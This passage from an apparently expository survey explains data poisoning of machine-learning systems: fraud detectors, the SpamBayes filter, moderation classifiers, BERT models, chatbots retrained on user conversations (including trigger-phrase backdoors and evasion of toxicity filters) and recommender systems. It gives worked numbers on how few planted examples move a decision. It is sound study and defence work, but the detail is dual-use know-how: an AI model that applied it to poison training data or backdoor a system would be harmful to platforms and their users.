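The Milan study ran only the last condition. Researchers could also test the retrained detector on frauds against customers whom the attacker never touched. If it missed more of those than before, the boundary itself must have moved. The study's seven measures of the attack cover only the attacker's own payments and victims. Until someone runs such a comparison, it is best to treat the losses as evidence of evasion, with an added poisoning effect whose size is unknown but probably small.

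### Frauds that nobody reports

The simulation assumes that bank staff review only the payments the detector flags, and that a victim is safe only after a payment is flagged. Paladini and colleagues consider this realistic because staff usually work this way. But it also means that no customer notices missing money and calls the bank during the two months. In the worst case, the average victim loses about €34,000, at a bank where the average transfer was less than €1,800.

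Customer reports would weaken the attack by ending the theft from the affected account and changing the training labels. In the card system described earlier, the bank blocked a large majority of compromised cards within ten days of the first fraud. If customers reported the Milan frauds that quickly, many would be labelled as fraud by the first two-weekly retraining and would tighten the boundary instead.

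An investigator who finds one fraudulent transfer would normally check the account's other recent payments, but the study describes no step in which the bank goes back and relabels frauds it had already accepted. The detectors flagged more than half of the victims' accounts even in the most successful attack with limited knowledge, so such a step could remove much of the poison from the training set.

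The assumption is more plausible for small thefts. In the cheapest attack, on the random forest, the average planted payment was under €500. A customer might overlook a payment of that size for weeks, especially on a business account with many transfers. The attacker would earn less per payment but might keep the false labels in place longer.

The data are also more than ten years old, and customers' habits and banks' checks have changed since. The simulation therefore cannot show how much a fraudster could steal from a bank today, but it shows that a detector can catch more than 90% of the frauds in its own test and still let through most payments an attacker designs around a customer's habits.

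### An attacker who can pay for labels

An attacker has more influence over labels at an online shop. *Data poisoning in action*, by the Finnish security company F-Secure, describes a shop that labels orders by waiting to see whether the customer pays. An attacker can place and pay for orders that resemble the ones they intend to leave unpaid later. The paid orders are correctly labelled "legitimate", as in clean-label poisoning. F-Secure also warns that an attacker may be able to change an existing label by paying late or by disputing a decision with customer support.

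F-Secure ran the experiment on 200 generated points instead of shop data. Each point belonged to one of two classes and had only two features, so that the results could be drawn on a page. F-Secure trained a logistic regression and a support vector machine on them. The support vector machine could draw a curved boundary, unlike the linear ones in most of the earlier experiments. F-Secure then used an optimizer to choose where to add each poisoned point, much as Biggio and colleagues had done in 2012.

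| Attack | Logistic regression | Support vector machine with a curved boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce accuracy for everyone | From 91.5% to 53% | From 95% to 81.5% |
| Change the answer for one chosen point | 21 added points | 12 added points |

F-Secure calls the second attack a backdoor, but it targets one input without using a trigger. The results agree with the earlier calculations for local and global classifiers. The curved boundary was easier to bend around one input, while the straight one took more points to move, but moving it did more general damage.

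Twelve added points make up 5.7% of the combined data, and 21 make up 9.5%. These shares are hundreds of times the share in the Milan attacks. A large shop would have far more genuine orders near the target, and the attacker would have to pay for each planted order.

The optimizer could also place points where a real shop would not accept them. Against logistic regression, it put the poisoned points as far as possible from the class whose label they carried. In the shop, such a point would be an order that looks very much like fraud but that the attacker pays for. A detector that was already working would block the order, so the payment meant to make it look legitimate would never go through. The experiment shows how the two models respond to poisoned points, but it does not estimate what an attack on a shop would cost.

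### Studies in which the detector never learns

Many studies of attacks on fraud detectors do not test poisoning. In the 2020 study by Carminati and colleagues, the attacker trains a surrogate model, designs frauds and submits them to an existing detector, and the study measures the evasion rate. Paladini and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Cartella and colleagues that adapted image attacks to payment data, limiting which fields the attacker could edit. It also measured how similar the altered payments would look to a human reviewer. These attacks, too, aimed to get individual payments past the detector.

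The same applies when a generative model produces the frauds. If researchers train a detector once, generate artificial payments and count how many it accepts, they have measured evasion, however realistic the payments are. The word "synthetic" can mislead here, because poisoning attacks usually use synthetic examples too. A benchmark that alters payments in the test set and reports the drop in accuracy also measures evasion. These experiments provide evidence about poisoning only if researchers add the payments to a training set and compare the retrained model with one trained without them.

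When a fraudster cannot choose labels, the evasion rate sets an upper limit on the share of their payments that can enter the training set as "legitimate". In the Milan attacks with limited knowledge, the detectors accepted between 49% and 83% of the attacker's payments. Later disputes and reviews would reduce the share labelled legitimate.

*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* noted in 2023 that most attacks had been developed against static systems, although fraud detectors work on a stream of data. Research on systems that keep learning had only recently begun and was mainly theoretical. Two studies from 2026 each fill part of this gap. Alparslan's test on credit card payments isolated the effect of poisoning but did not take the order of the payments into account. Tan and colleagues kept that order in their Coinbase replay, but because the fraud was recorded, the fraudsters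 could not respond to the retrained model.

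## Experiments on spam filters and content moderation

Spam can damage a filter that trains on it even when the filter correctly recognizes it as spam, whereas a bank fraudster can plant a false label only with a payment that gets past the detector. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated this on SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The attacker could write anything in the body of a message but had little control over its headers, and every attack message entered the training set as spam. The attacker wanted the filter to block legitimate mail, because users who keep finding ordinary messages in the spam folder may switch the filter off, which lets all the spam through.

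### How ordinary words become signs of spam

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1:

score = share of spam containing the word / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

The filter adjusts the scores of rare words towards a preset value, then combines the scores of up to 150 words that most strongly indicate spam or legitimate mail into one overall score. By default, a message scoring up to 0.15 is labelled legitimate, one scoring above 0.9 is labelled spam, and anything in between is labelled "unsure". An attacker doesn't have to push a legitimate message's score above 0.9, because an "unsure" label can be nearly as bad for the user.

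When a filter trains on a spam message full of ordinary words, it raises the spam scores of all those words at once. In the simplest attack, each message contained an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another version used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, including slang and common misspellings. Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, plus the attack messages. When 101 messages built from the Usenet list made up 1% of the training data, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, while its classification of spam hardly changed.

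The scoring formula explains why so few messages are enough. The table shows how 101 attack messages would affect the scores of three words in a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, without the adjustment for rare words.

| Legitimate messages with the word | Spam messages with the word | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
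| 5 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

The common word's score barely changes because thousands of legitimate messages already contain it. The last word, which might be a client's surname, goes from a sign of legitimate mail to a strong sign of spam. Rare words with extreme scores also tend to be among the 150 that determine how a message is classified.

The 1% figure understates the size of the attack. At a share of 2%, the Usenet attack messages contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. A limit on message length would probably have stopped this version, although Nelson and colleagues say that an attacker could adapt to such checks.

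### Blocking one particular message

A narrower attack needs much shorter messages. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing words likely to appear in the bid, such as the names of the competitor's products and employees.

They tested this on 20 legitimate messages, with a mailbox of 5,000 messages and 300 attack messages. (The paper gives 300 as 16% of the mailbox, but it is 6%.) An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. When the attacker guessed half the words and used 100 attack messages, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

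Partial guesses work because a wrong guess barely weakens the attack. Suppose a word appears in 10 of the 2,500 spam messages and 10 of the 2,500 legitimate ones, so its score is 0.50. If all 300 attack messages include the word, its score rises to 0.97. If none do, the score falls only to 0.47, because the word now appears in a slightly smaller share of the spam. This attack is also harder to catch by rejecting training messages that worsen the filter's performance, because the message it targets hasn't arrived yet.

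SpamBayes is an easy target in one respect, because it scores each word separately and an attacker can raise thousands of scores without the changes interfering with each other. Newer text classifiers often start from a language model such as BERT, which interprets words in context. Plant found that BERT's performance fell by more than 30% on average across several tasks when more than half of the training data was poisoned. Narrower attacks can succeed with much less poisoned data. *A compound data poisoning technique* reports a success rate of about 90% on a similar kind of model after poisoning 0.5% of the training set with a combination of false labels and inserted text. These experiments measured different things, so the gap between 50% and 0.5% reflects the attackers' different goals more than differences between the models.

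### Comments that work against one target

*The perils of stealthy data poisoning attacks in misogynistic content moderation* (Enneifer, Baccini and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who adds comments to the training set so that the retrained classifier allows a chosen misogynistic comment. Earlier attacks on text classifiers often relied on a trigger phrase. This one adds copies or paraphrases of comments already in the training data, so there is no odd phrase for a reviewer to notice.

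The attacker looks for "opponents", training examples that push the model towards the wrong answer on the target. In the influence formula, these examples lower the target's estimated probability of being abusive. An opponent of a misogynistic comment would usually be a similar comment labelled "harmless". If a reviewer would agree with that label, adding a paraphrase of that similar comment is clean-label poisoning.

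*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) tested how much a few opponents can matter to a BERT classifier for toxic comments. It examined 40 of the classifier's mistakes where the estimated probability was between 0.3 and 0.7. Removing a mistake's 50 strongest opponents from the training set and retraining corrected it 73% of the time, while average accuracy fell by only 0.01%. A second test kept the comments but deleted the most harmful word from each of the top 200 opponents, which corrected 70% of the mistakes.

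Enneifer and colleagues found on two data sets that a small fraction of poisoned comments could be enough to change a classifier's answer on a target comment, while its performance on other comments was "virtually unaffected". Poisoned comments selected using one model also worked on others, so an attacker may not need access to the platform's own classifier. The attacker would still have to get the comments into the training set with the labels the attack needs, which is harder on a platform that reviews new examples carefully.

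Success also depends on the target. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, warn that average success rates can hide large differences between easy and hard targets. A sarcastic remark near the decision boundary is probably much easier to protect than an explicit threat. The experiment with removed opponents used only borderline cases, so its 73% result probably doesn't apply to clear ones.

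### Grey areas and the report button

Content moderators often have no underlying fact to check, whereas in a payment dispute there usually is one, namely whether the cardholder made the payment. United Nations University's *Defining and Detecting Online Misogyny* (2026) describes two competing sets of categories that researchers use to label misogynistic text. One has five categories, including "derailing", and the other has four, with no obvious place for derailing. Two annotators using different schemes could label the same comment differently without either making a mistake.

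Attackers can exploit this disagreement because a false label on an ambiguous post is hard to recognize as false. A group can easily supply such labels by sending thousands of user reports. In *Personalized Models Resistant to Malicious Attacks for Human-centered Trusted AI* (2023), Ferdinan and Kocoń describe groups that report posts on a topic as offensive for political or ideological reasons, and consider it a particular challenge when owners train general hate speech filters on such data.

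The group in that case wants false positives. A fraudster gains nothing directly when a bank blocks honest customers, but a political group may want its opponents' harmless posts removed. Attackers can also use reports to cause false negatives, as the spammers in Gmail did.

### How four accounts can change a label

Suppose a platform asks users whether a post breaks its rules and labels the post with the majority answer. Nine ordinary users vote on each of 1,000 ambiguous posts about some political topic, and each user has a 40% chance of voting to block a given post. About 267 of the posts get at least five votes to block, and the platform labels them "blocked".

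Now a group uses four accounts to vote to block every post. Each post gets 13 votes, so seven make a majority, and the group needs only three ordinary users to agree with it. About 768 posts are labeled "blocked" as a result, roughly 500 more than before, and the group didn't have to break into any system.

The same four accounts would achieve very little on clearly harmless posts. If each ordinary user had a 5% chance of voting to block, the group would change the outcome for about 8 posts in 1,000. It would need many more accounts to get such posts blocked, and the pattern would be easier to spot. However, the example also favours the platform by assuming that users can vote to keep a post. Many report buttons only let users object, so there are no votes in a post's favour to outweigh the group's.

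This becomes poisoning once the filter trains on the labels. In the training data, the share of these ambiguous posts labeled "blocked" has risen from 27% to 77%. A filter that learned this pattern would block most new posts of the same kind, including posts by people the group had never reported.

How much human review helps depends on which posts the moderators see. Suppose moderators also find that 40% of these ambiguous posts break the rules, and judge each post independently of the votes. The table shows how many of the 1,000 posts end up labeled "blocked".

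| How the platform sets the label | Without the group | With the group |
|---|---|---|
| Votes alone | 267 | 768 |
| Moderators check every post that the votes would block | 107 | 307 |
| The same, but moderators have time for only 300 posts | 107 | 588 |
| Moderators label all 1,000 posts | 400 | 400 |

In the second row, moderators overturn 60% of the blocked labels, but the group still nearly triples the number of blocked labels by deciding which posts moderators review. Nobody checks the posts that the votes leave up, although moderators would have blocked some of them. The group also nearly triples the moderators' workload. As a result, in the third row, 468 posts keep the label the votes gave them because nobody had time to review them.

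The group loses all its influence only in the last row, where votes no longer affect the labels. Labelling everything is expensive, but a platform could get the same protection by having moderators label a random sample and training only on that. With a sample of 100 posts, it would expect about 40 "blocked" labels with or without the group, but the filter would have a tenth as many examples to learn from.

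These numbers hold only if moderators ignore the reports. If seeing 7 complaints out of 13 made them more likely to agree, and they upheld 60% of the blocked labels, the 307 in the second row would become 461. A platform could reduce this bias by hiding the votes from moderators.

### Annotators who lie

Platforms can also use a person's past labels to judge how believable the next one is. Ferdinan and Kocoń tested a version of this idea with models that take into account who supplied each label. They used GoEmotions, a set of about 58,000 Reddit comments labelled by 82 annotators, with up to five annotators per comment. The models predicted whether a particular person would find a comment positive, negative, neutral or ambiguous. The study was motivated by the malicious reporting of offensive content, although its experiments concerned sentiment.

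The standard model gave the same prediction for everyone. A personalized model also received the annotator's identity, so it could learn each person's habits. In the first experiment, every comment contained at least one of 15 common words, such as "government" or "religion". Half of the annotators were malicious, and each of their true answers had a set chance of being replaced with a false "negative". Ferdinan and Kocoń then tested the models only on the honest annotators' answers.

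They measured performance with R², which is 100% for perfect predictions and 0% for a model that does no better than always guessing the average.

| Chance that a malicious annotator lies | Standard model | Personalized model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.9% | 28.2% |
| 37.5% | 19.7% | 27.5% |
| 50% | 13.6% | 26.7% |

In the last row, roughly a quarter of the labels were false, assuming both groups labelled about the same number of comments. The standard model lost almost half of its predictive power. The personalized model lost very little, probably because it could attribute most of the false labels to the people who supplied them.

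The second experiment was closer to a working service. Only half of the comments contained one of the chosen words, and Ferdinan and Kocoń varied the number of malicious annotators, who now lied whenever such a word appeared. They found no significant difference between the models until more than 30% of the annotators were malicious. At 40%, the personalized model did significantly better than the standard one, as did a more elaborate version that learns a detailed profile of each annotator and a separate effect for each word. At 50%, only the elaborate version still did significantly better than the standard model. Ferdinan and Kocoń think the simpler personalized model failed because too few people had labelled each comment for it to learn much from their identities.

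Few platforms would have a user base that is 30% malicious. But a group could concentrate its effort on particular posts, rather than spreading it evenly as in the simulation. In the earlier example, four accounts supplied 31% of the votes on the posts that mattered to them, though the platform might have had millions of accounts.

Personalization also suits filtering individual feeds better than removing posts for everyone. *Multi-Modal Personalized Hate Speech Analysis using Differential Dataset Cartography*, by Kocoń, Baran and Kanclerz, describes a hate-speech model that learns from each user's past decisions about offensive content. A platform could use such a model to hide posts from the people who would object to them, and a malicious user would then mostly affect their own feed. But to decide whether to remove a post for everyone, the platform needs a single answer. If it averages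 the predictions for all users, malicious accounts can influence the result again. It would have to identify which accounts to exclude, and someone who labels honestly for months before joining a campaign would be hard to spot in advance.

### When the owner multiplies the examples

Moderation teams often have few examples of a new kind of abuse, so they may generate more. In *Enhancing misogyny detection through context-aware semantic enrichment*, Mohasseb and Amer used three methods to paraphrase the text they gave to misogyny classifiers, and detection improved. If each method produced one paraphrase, a single comment would become four training examples. If an attacker had written that comment to poison the classifier, the team would have added three more poisoned examples to its own training data.

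The effect of generated variants on the poisoning share depends on which examples the owner expands. Suppose a training set has 10,000 older examples and 100 of a new kind of abuse, and an attacker supplied 20 of the new ones. The poisoning share is 0.2%. If the owner generates nine variants of every example, the share stays the same. If the owner generates them only for the new kind, there are 1,000 new examples, including 200 that the attacker supplied or that were derived from the attacker's, and the share rises to 1.8%. Owners have good reason to expand only the new kind, because the older kinds of abuse already have plenty of examples.

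Expanding the whole set with variants of each example can also help an attacker when the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. The earlier rare-trigger attack on a logistic regression needed seven planted examples. With nine variants of each, one accepted example would be enough if the variants kept the trigger. However, paraphrasing might well remove an unusual phrase, which would accidentally protect the owner.

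Paraphrasing can also introduce false labels. A reviewer might correctly mark a borderline joke as harmless, and an automatic paraphrase might then turn it into an insult. If the paraphrase keeps the original label without another check, the training set contains an insult marked "harmless". Posts near the decision boundary are the most likely to cross it when paraphrased, and they are the ones an attacker would choose to submit.

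Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that poisoning about 1% of the training data could cause large errors in a safety classifier whose owner retrains it on synthetic variants of recent attacks.

Synthetic variants can also weaken certified defences. Levine and Feizi's voting method relies on each planted example reaching only one model. If the owner assigns variants to models separately, one planted example and its nine variants could reach ten models. A certificate for 200 insertions would then cover only 20 submissions. The owner can avoid this by assigning each original and its variants to the same model. Recording which original each variant came from would also let the owner delete them all if the original turned out to be poisoned.

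### Chatbots that learn from their users

Some owners also retrain their chatbots periodically on recent conversations with users. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) studies attacks on such chatbots. The study is relevant to moderation because the usual way to protect these chatbots is to filter their training data with a toxicity classifier. It doesn't measure how a decision boundary moves, because chatbots generate text rather than classify it.

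The attacker in this study runs automated accounts that use abusive language in conversations with the chatbot. The owner trains the chatbot to imitate the users' side of each conversation, so that it doesn't repeat its own mistakes. Some of the abuse therefore becomes an example of how to reply. The attacker can't write the chatbot's side of the conversation or control what other users say. Weeks and colleagues tested attacks meant to make the chatbot abusive towards everyone, and attacks meant to make it abusive only when a certain phrase appears.

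Both kinds of attack could work, but the second was harder to carry out than similar backdoors in classifiers. Chatbots trained for qualities such as empathy were more resistant. Accounts that used a language model to write abuse suited to the conversation did more damage than accounts that repeated abusive remarks from an existing collection.

All the defences that Weeks and colleagues tested relied on a toxicity classifier, either to clean the training data, to guide the training or to check the chatbot's replies. Attackers could get past these classifiers by making small changes to their text with existing tools. This is ordinary evasion of the classifier, but it also poisons the chatbot, because the text that the classifier wrongly accepts goes into the chatbot's training data. The researchers also assumed that the defender knew what kind of abusive language to expect, which a real owner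 might not.

An attacker who had already poisoned the toxicity classifier wouldn't need to disguise the text. A classifier that had learned to accept one kind of abuse would leave that abuse in the training data of every chatbot whose data it cleaned. None of these studies tested the two attacks together. Later, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examined a less direct route into generators and found that comments on ordinary web pages can end up in the data that developers use to train language models from scratch. It suggests that developers remove the comments or filter them separately from the rest of the page.

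## Experiments on recommender systems

A recommender system estimates how much a person will like each item and shows the highest-ranked ones, rather than sorting inputs into "allowed" and "blocked". An attacker who wants more people to see a film only needs it to outscore the last item on their lists. If a list has 40 places, a small increase in score is enough for a film ranked 41st, while one ranked 500th can rise 400 places and still not be shown.

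In a recommender system, the attacker supplies the label directly, as a rating or a click, because nobody can prove that a customer didn't enjoy a film. The counterpart of an edge case is a plausible profile of an invented customer who likes what many real customers like and also likes the attacker's item.

### How two invented customers lift a film

Neighbourhood methods predict a person's rating from the ratings of people with similar taste. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, give a common version:

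prediction = person's average + Σ [similarity × (neighbour's rating − neighbour's average)] / Σ similarity

Similarity is the correlation between two people's ratings, and the sums cover the most similar people who have rated the item. In the table below, the service has two films that could fill the one free place in Ana's list.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Target | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
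| Ana | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | ? | ? |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Cleo | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |
| Each invented profile | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | – |

Ben and Cleo each have a similarity of 0.9 with Ana, and all three give an average rating of 3. Ana's predicted ratings are 2 for the target and 3.5 for the rival, so she sees the rival.

The attacker gives films A to D their average ratings, rounded to whole numbers. These happen to match Ana's ratings, so each invented profile has a similarity of 1 with her. Each profile's average rating is 3.4, so its 5 for the target counts as 1.6 above average. One profile raises the target's predicted rating to 3.37, two raise it to 3.79 and three raise it to 4.00. Two invented profiles are enough for the target to replace the rival.

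The attack needs so few profiles because Ben is the only real person who has rated the target. If 20 people as similar to Ana as Ben is had each rated it one point below their average, and the system used all their ratings, two profiles would raise the prediction only from 2 to 2.26. The attacker would need 25 profiles to lift the target above the rival.

### A hundred profiles among 7,463 users

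Lam and Riedl tested this attack on about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of the film site MovieLens. They added 25, 50 or 100 invented users, who gave the top rating to 22 target films. Their ratings of all other films were either random or scattered around each film's average. Half of the searches on MovieLens ended within the first 40 films. The table shows how many of the 22 targets the average user would find in a top-40 list. These numbers are calculated from the percentage changes in the paper.

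| Invented users | Prediction from similar users | Prediction from similar films |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 25, random ratings | 4.6 | 0.60 |
| 100, random ratings | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 25, ratings near each film's average | 7.9 | 0.62 |
| 100, ratings near each film's average | 11.5 | 0.52 |

The method in the last column predicts Ana's rating of a film from her own ratings of similar films. Attacks probably affected this method less because the attacker can change which films count as similar but can't change Ana's ratings. One attack on it also backfired. When 100 users with random ratings gave the targets the lowest score, the targets appeared more than four times as often, and Lam and Riedl weren't sure why.

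They also checked whether the attack on similar users worked only because the system used 20 neighbours, few enough for fake users to displace easily. With 500 neighbours, the results hardly changed, and the system was slightly easier to attack.

The owner would have had trouble noticing any of this from overall accuracy, because the average error never rose by more than 0.023 points on the five-point scale. A hundred invented users made up only 1.3% of all users, but each rated every film, so together they supplied about a quarter of all ratings. Lam and Riedl note that an owner could easily find them by looking for users with unreasonably many ratings.

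When the system based its recommendations on similar users, films with few ratings gained the most places in people's lists. New films also have few ratings, and their sellers stand to benefit most from promoting them.

### Attacks on matrix factorization

Matrix factorization describes each user by a short list of numbers u, and each item by another list v of the same length. The predicted rating is their product, u·v. The owner chooses the numbers that minimize

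Σ (rating − u·v)² + λ (Σ‖u‖² + Σ‖v‖²)

where the first sum covers all known ratings. At the solution, each item's numbers satisfy

λv = Σ (rating − u·v) u

with one term for each person who rated the item. As in logistic regression, each example pulls in proportion to its prediction error. An invented profile's ratings of popular items give it a u close to those of the attacker's intended audience. Its rating of the target then pulls the target's v towards that audience.

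Suppose u and v are single numbers, ratings run from −2 to 2, λ is 1 and everyone who rates the target has u = 1. Then v is the sum of the target's ratings divided by one more than their number. Four real ratings of −1 give v = −0.8. Four invented ratings of 2 raise it to 0.44, so the predicted rating goes from bad to fairly good. If 400 real people had rated the target −1, the same four profiles would move v only from about −1.00 to −0.97. (This leaves out the effect of the invented ratings on everyone else's numbers.)

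Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, used these equations to solve the attacker's two-level problem for a recommender system. They assumed an attacker who knew everything about the system and wanted to make its predictions worse overall, raise or lower one item's predicted ratings, or raise one item's predicted ratings while changing other predictions as little as possible. They tested the attacks on a MovieLens dataset of 20 million ratings from 138,000 users.

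Optimized profiles did more damage than random ones. But the most damaging profiles contained ratings for films chosen at random, whereas real people mostly rate popular films, so a standard statistical test could tell the fake profiles from real ones. Li and colleagues then changed the attack to make the fake profiles also resemble those of real users. These profiles did slightly less damage, but the same test could no longer distinguish them from real ones. The test compared only which films had been rated, so a detector that used other information might still have found the fake profiles.

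Later attacks directly targeted the recommendation lists that users see. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) used the influence function to find the users who matter most for promoting a given item. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2018) attacked a recommender that works from a graph of users and items. After they added 1% fake users, the recommender suggested the target item to 580 times more real users in certain scenarios.

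### False visits on five live websites

Lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed" need no ratings. The service counts how often people visit two items in the same session and calculates

similarity = joint visits / f(visits to one item, visits to the other)

In published descriptions, YouTube's divisor f was the product of the two videos' visit counts, and Amazon's was the square root of the product of the two items' counts. Dividing by visits favours obscure items. Suppose the last video on a popular video's recommendation list has 10,000 views, 100 of them joint visits with the popular video. To move a video with 500 views above it, an attacker needs 6 false joint visits under the product rule and 23 under the square root rule. YouTube also excluded videos with very few views.

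In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (2017), Yang and Gong tested these attacks on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. On each site they picked 20 items to promote and 20 to demote. For three weeks, a program on a single computer opened each target together with related items, up to about 3,000 times every 12 hours. An attempt succeeded if the promoted item appeared on the related item's recommendation list, or if the demoted item disappeared from it.

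On YouTube, each promoted video ended up on the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos on average, which together had over 600,000 views. More than half of the attempts on YouTube succeeded, but Yang and Gong chose only modestly popular videos, with 500 to 10,000 views. Promoted restaurants on Yelp reached more than 20 lists on average, and promoted people on LinkedIn were added to about 15. Demoting an item took more false visits than promoting one because the attacker had to lift several other items above it.

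Yang and Gong could not afford to manipulate recommendation lists based on purchases. Amazon showed lists based on views only when an item had few recent sales, and switched to purchase-based lists when sales rose. eBay gave much more weight to visits from registered users, so Yang and Gong registered ten accounts.

The researchers wrote that they knew of no way to get such results without affecting real services. They kept the attacks small, reported them to the companies and confirmed that the study was exempt from ethics-board review. They targeted 25 accounts of their own to test personal recommendations on YouTube. Even so, real visitors saw the altered lists, and the demoted items included other people's restaurants and LinkedIn profiles.

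Related-item lists also change without an attack, and the study doesn't describe a comparison with items that weren't attacked. But a randomly chosen video would be very unlikely to join 200 lists in three weeks by chance, so the experiment is strong evidence that outsiders could alter these live recommenders in 2017. The sites may have changed their methods since.

### Linking the target to an easier item

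Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, note that earlier attacks typically needed fake users equal to at least 1% of a platform's real users, or 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users. Their attack needs fewer because it promotes the target item through a second item that the intended audience is already more inclined to like. The fake users interact with both items, so promoting the second item also promotes the target.

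The attacker trains a surrogate model on half of the data, without knowing which model the service uses. Mao and colleagues used matrix factorization as the surrogate and tested the invented users' profiles on another matrix factorization model and two neural networks. The table shows how often one of the neural networks put the target in a user's top 20 when invented users made up 0.1% of the attacker's half of the data.

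| Data set | Interactions per item, on average | Invented users | No attack | Earlier attack | Linked attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon art supplies | 5 | 9 | 0.05% | 0.06% | 0.78% |
| Amazon books | 8 | 10 | 0.00% | 0.10% | 0.76% |
| Steam video games | 34 | 15 | 0.00% | 0.12% | 0.94% |
| MovieLens | 233 | 3 | 6.41% | 6.41% | 6.72% |

The ten invented users made up a tiny share of the training data, but they outnumbered the people who had interacted with the average book. As with the four invented ratings above, their effect depends mainly on how much data the target already has. On MovieLens, where the average film had 233 interactions, three invented users had little effect.

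The absolute gains are also small. The best result on the book data, against the matrix factorization model, was 1.14%. All the book percentages are multiples of about 0.095, which suggests that the test covered 1,050 users and that the target reached 12 of them in the best case.

The smallest attack that Mao and colleagues tested on MovieLens, at a share of 0.05%, consisted of a single invented user. It raised the factorization's rate from 5.82% to 6.20%. But the two runs without an attack differed by more than that, at 5.36% and 5.82%, so the result could be chance. The effect is clearer on the book data, where the rate rose from zero to 0.38%.

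Researchers have proposed similar attacks on newer recommenders. A generative recommender produces its next suggestion piece by piece, as a language model produces text. *AlignPoison* (2026) describes an attack that teaches such a system to suggest the target after a popular item. The attacker can add interaction histories but knows nothing about the model and sees only public signals, such as a list of bestsellers. Other systems also use customers' reviews, so a fake profile with only ratings may no longer be convincing. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) adds generated reviews that justify the false ratings and might also persuade human readers.

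### Fans who rearrange their playlists

Real customers can coordinate in much the same way. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, 2023) modelled a group of users who pool their data and agree on how each member should change their own. They concluded that even a very small share of users can exert significant control over what a platform's model learns. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Soziale Grundlagen der Informatik* page, experiments with language models on freelancers' résumés supported the theory, and success rose quickly as more workers took part.

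In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) used a million Spotify playlists to train a public version of the model that the streaming service Deezer had used to continue its users' playlists. Each fan in a simulated group added the same new song to one playlist. The group could choose only where in the playlist to put the song.

The study measured success by amplification, which is the share of other people's playlists that received the song as a recommendation, divided by the share of playlists the fans had altered.

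| Playlists altered | Amplification, random position | Amplification, after the rarest song | Other playlists reached, after the rarest song |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 200 (0.02%) | 0 | 22.8 | 0.5% |
| about 1,000 (0.1%) | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| about 2,000 (0.2%) | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

Putting the new song after a rare one works because the data contains few other examples of what follows the rare song. Nearly half of the tracks in the data appear only once. If a rare song appears in two playlists and a fan controls one of them, the new song follows it half the time. Larger groups did better by putting the new song just before popular ones, which gave an amplification of about 10 when they controlled 2% of the playlists.

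The figures in the table are for fans who know how common every song is. A group with 1% of the playlists could get over 85% of the full effect by using public Spotify play counts instead, even though those counts were several years newer than the playlists. The group was a random sample of users, whereas real fans of one artist would have more similar playlists, which might limit the range of listeners they could reach.

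### Legitimate pressure or abuse

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner present the method as a way for little-known artists to reach more listeners. In their test, 80% of the model's recommendations went to 10% of artists. The fans used their own playlists, and the service hardly got worse for anyone. Even when the group controlled more than 3% of playlists, fewer than 15% of the new recommendations displaced a song that the listener would have wanted, and the losses did not fall on any particular artist. Hardt and colleagues were concerned with workers on digital platforms, and cite research linking management by algorithm to low pay, irregular hours and exhaustion. Users and workers have few other ways to influence such systems, and *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) treats both coordinated changes to data and "data strikes" as forms of leverage over platforms.

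One objection to this method is that listeners never agreed to hear a song because strangers had arranged their own playlists to promote it. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that one person with many playlists could use the method for private gain, and that popular artists could use it to increase their lead. The benefit might also shrink if every artist's fans did the same. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) offers a first theory of several groups acting at once, in which the results depend on the groups' sizes and how well their aims agree.

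The fans are poisoning the model by the definition used here, because they choose training examples for their effect on what it learns, but that doesn't settle whether they are doing anything wrong. Using real accounts doesn't make a campaign legitimate, since a group that mass-reports its opponents' harmless posts may also consist entirely of real people. Harm to others is a better test, and by that test the playlist campaign is more acceptable than the mass reports or the demotion of a competitor's restaurant. A platform would find the test hard to apply, however, because its training data record what people did but not why.

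### How the conditions differ from those for classifiers

Most recommenders do not screen ratings the way a fraud detector screens payments. A fake user can give a film the top rating even if the system predicts the lowest, so an attacker can poison the training data with the ratings that differ most from the system's predictions.

Later evidence is also less likely to correct the data, because nothing exposes a false rating the way a chargeback exposes a false fraud label. Real customers who see a bad film because of the attack may rate it poorly and push it back down. But Lam and Riedl cite an experiment in which people's ratings drifted towards the predictions they had seen, even manipulated ones. Some victims might therefore reinforce the attack.

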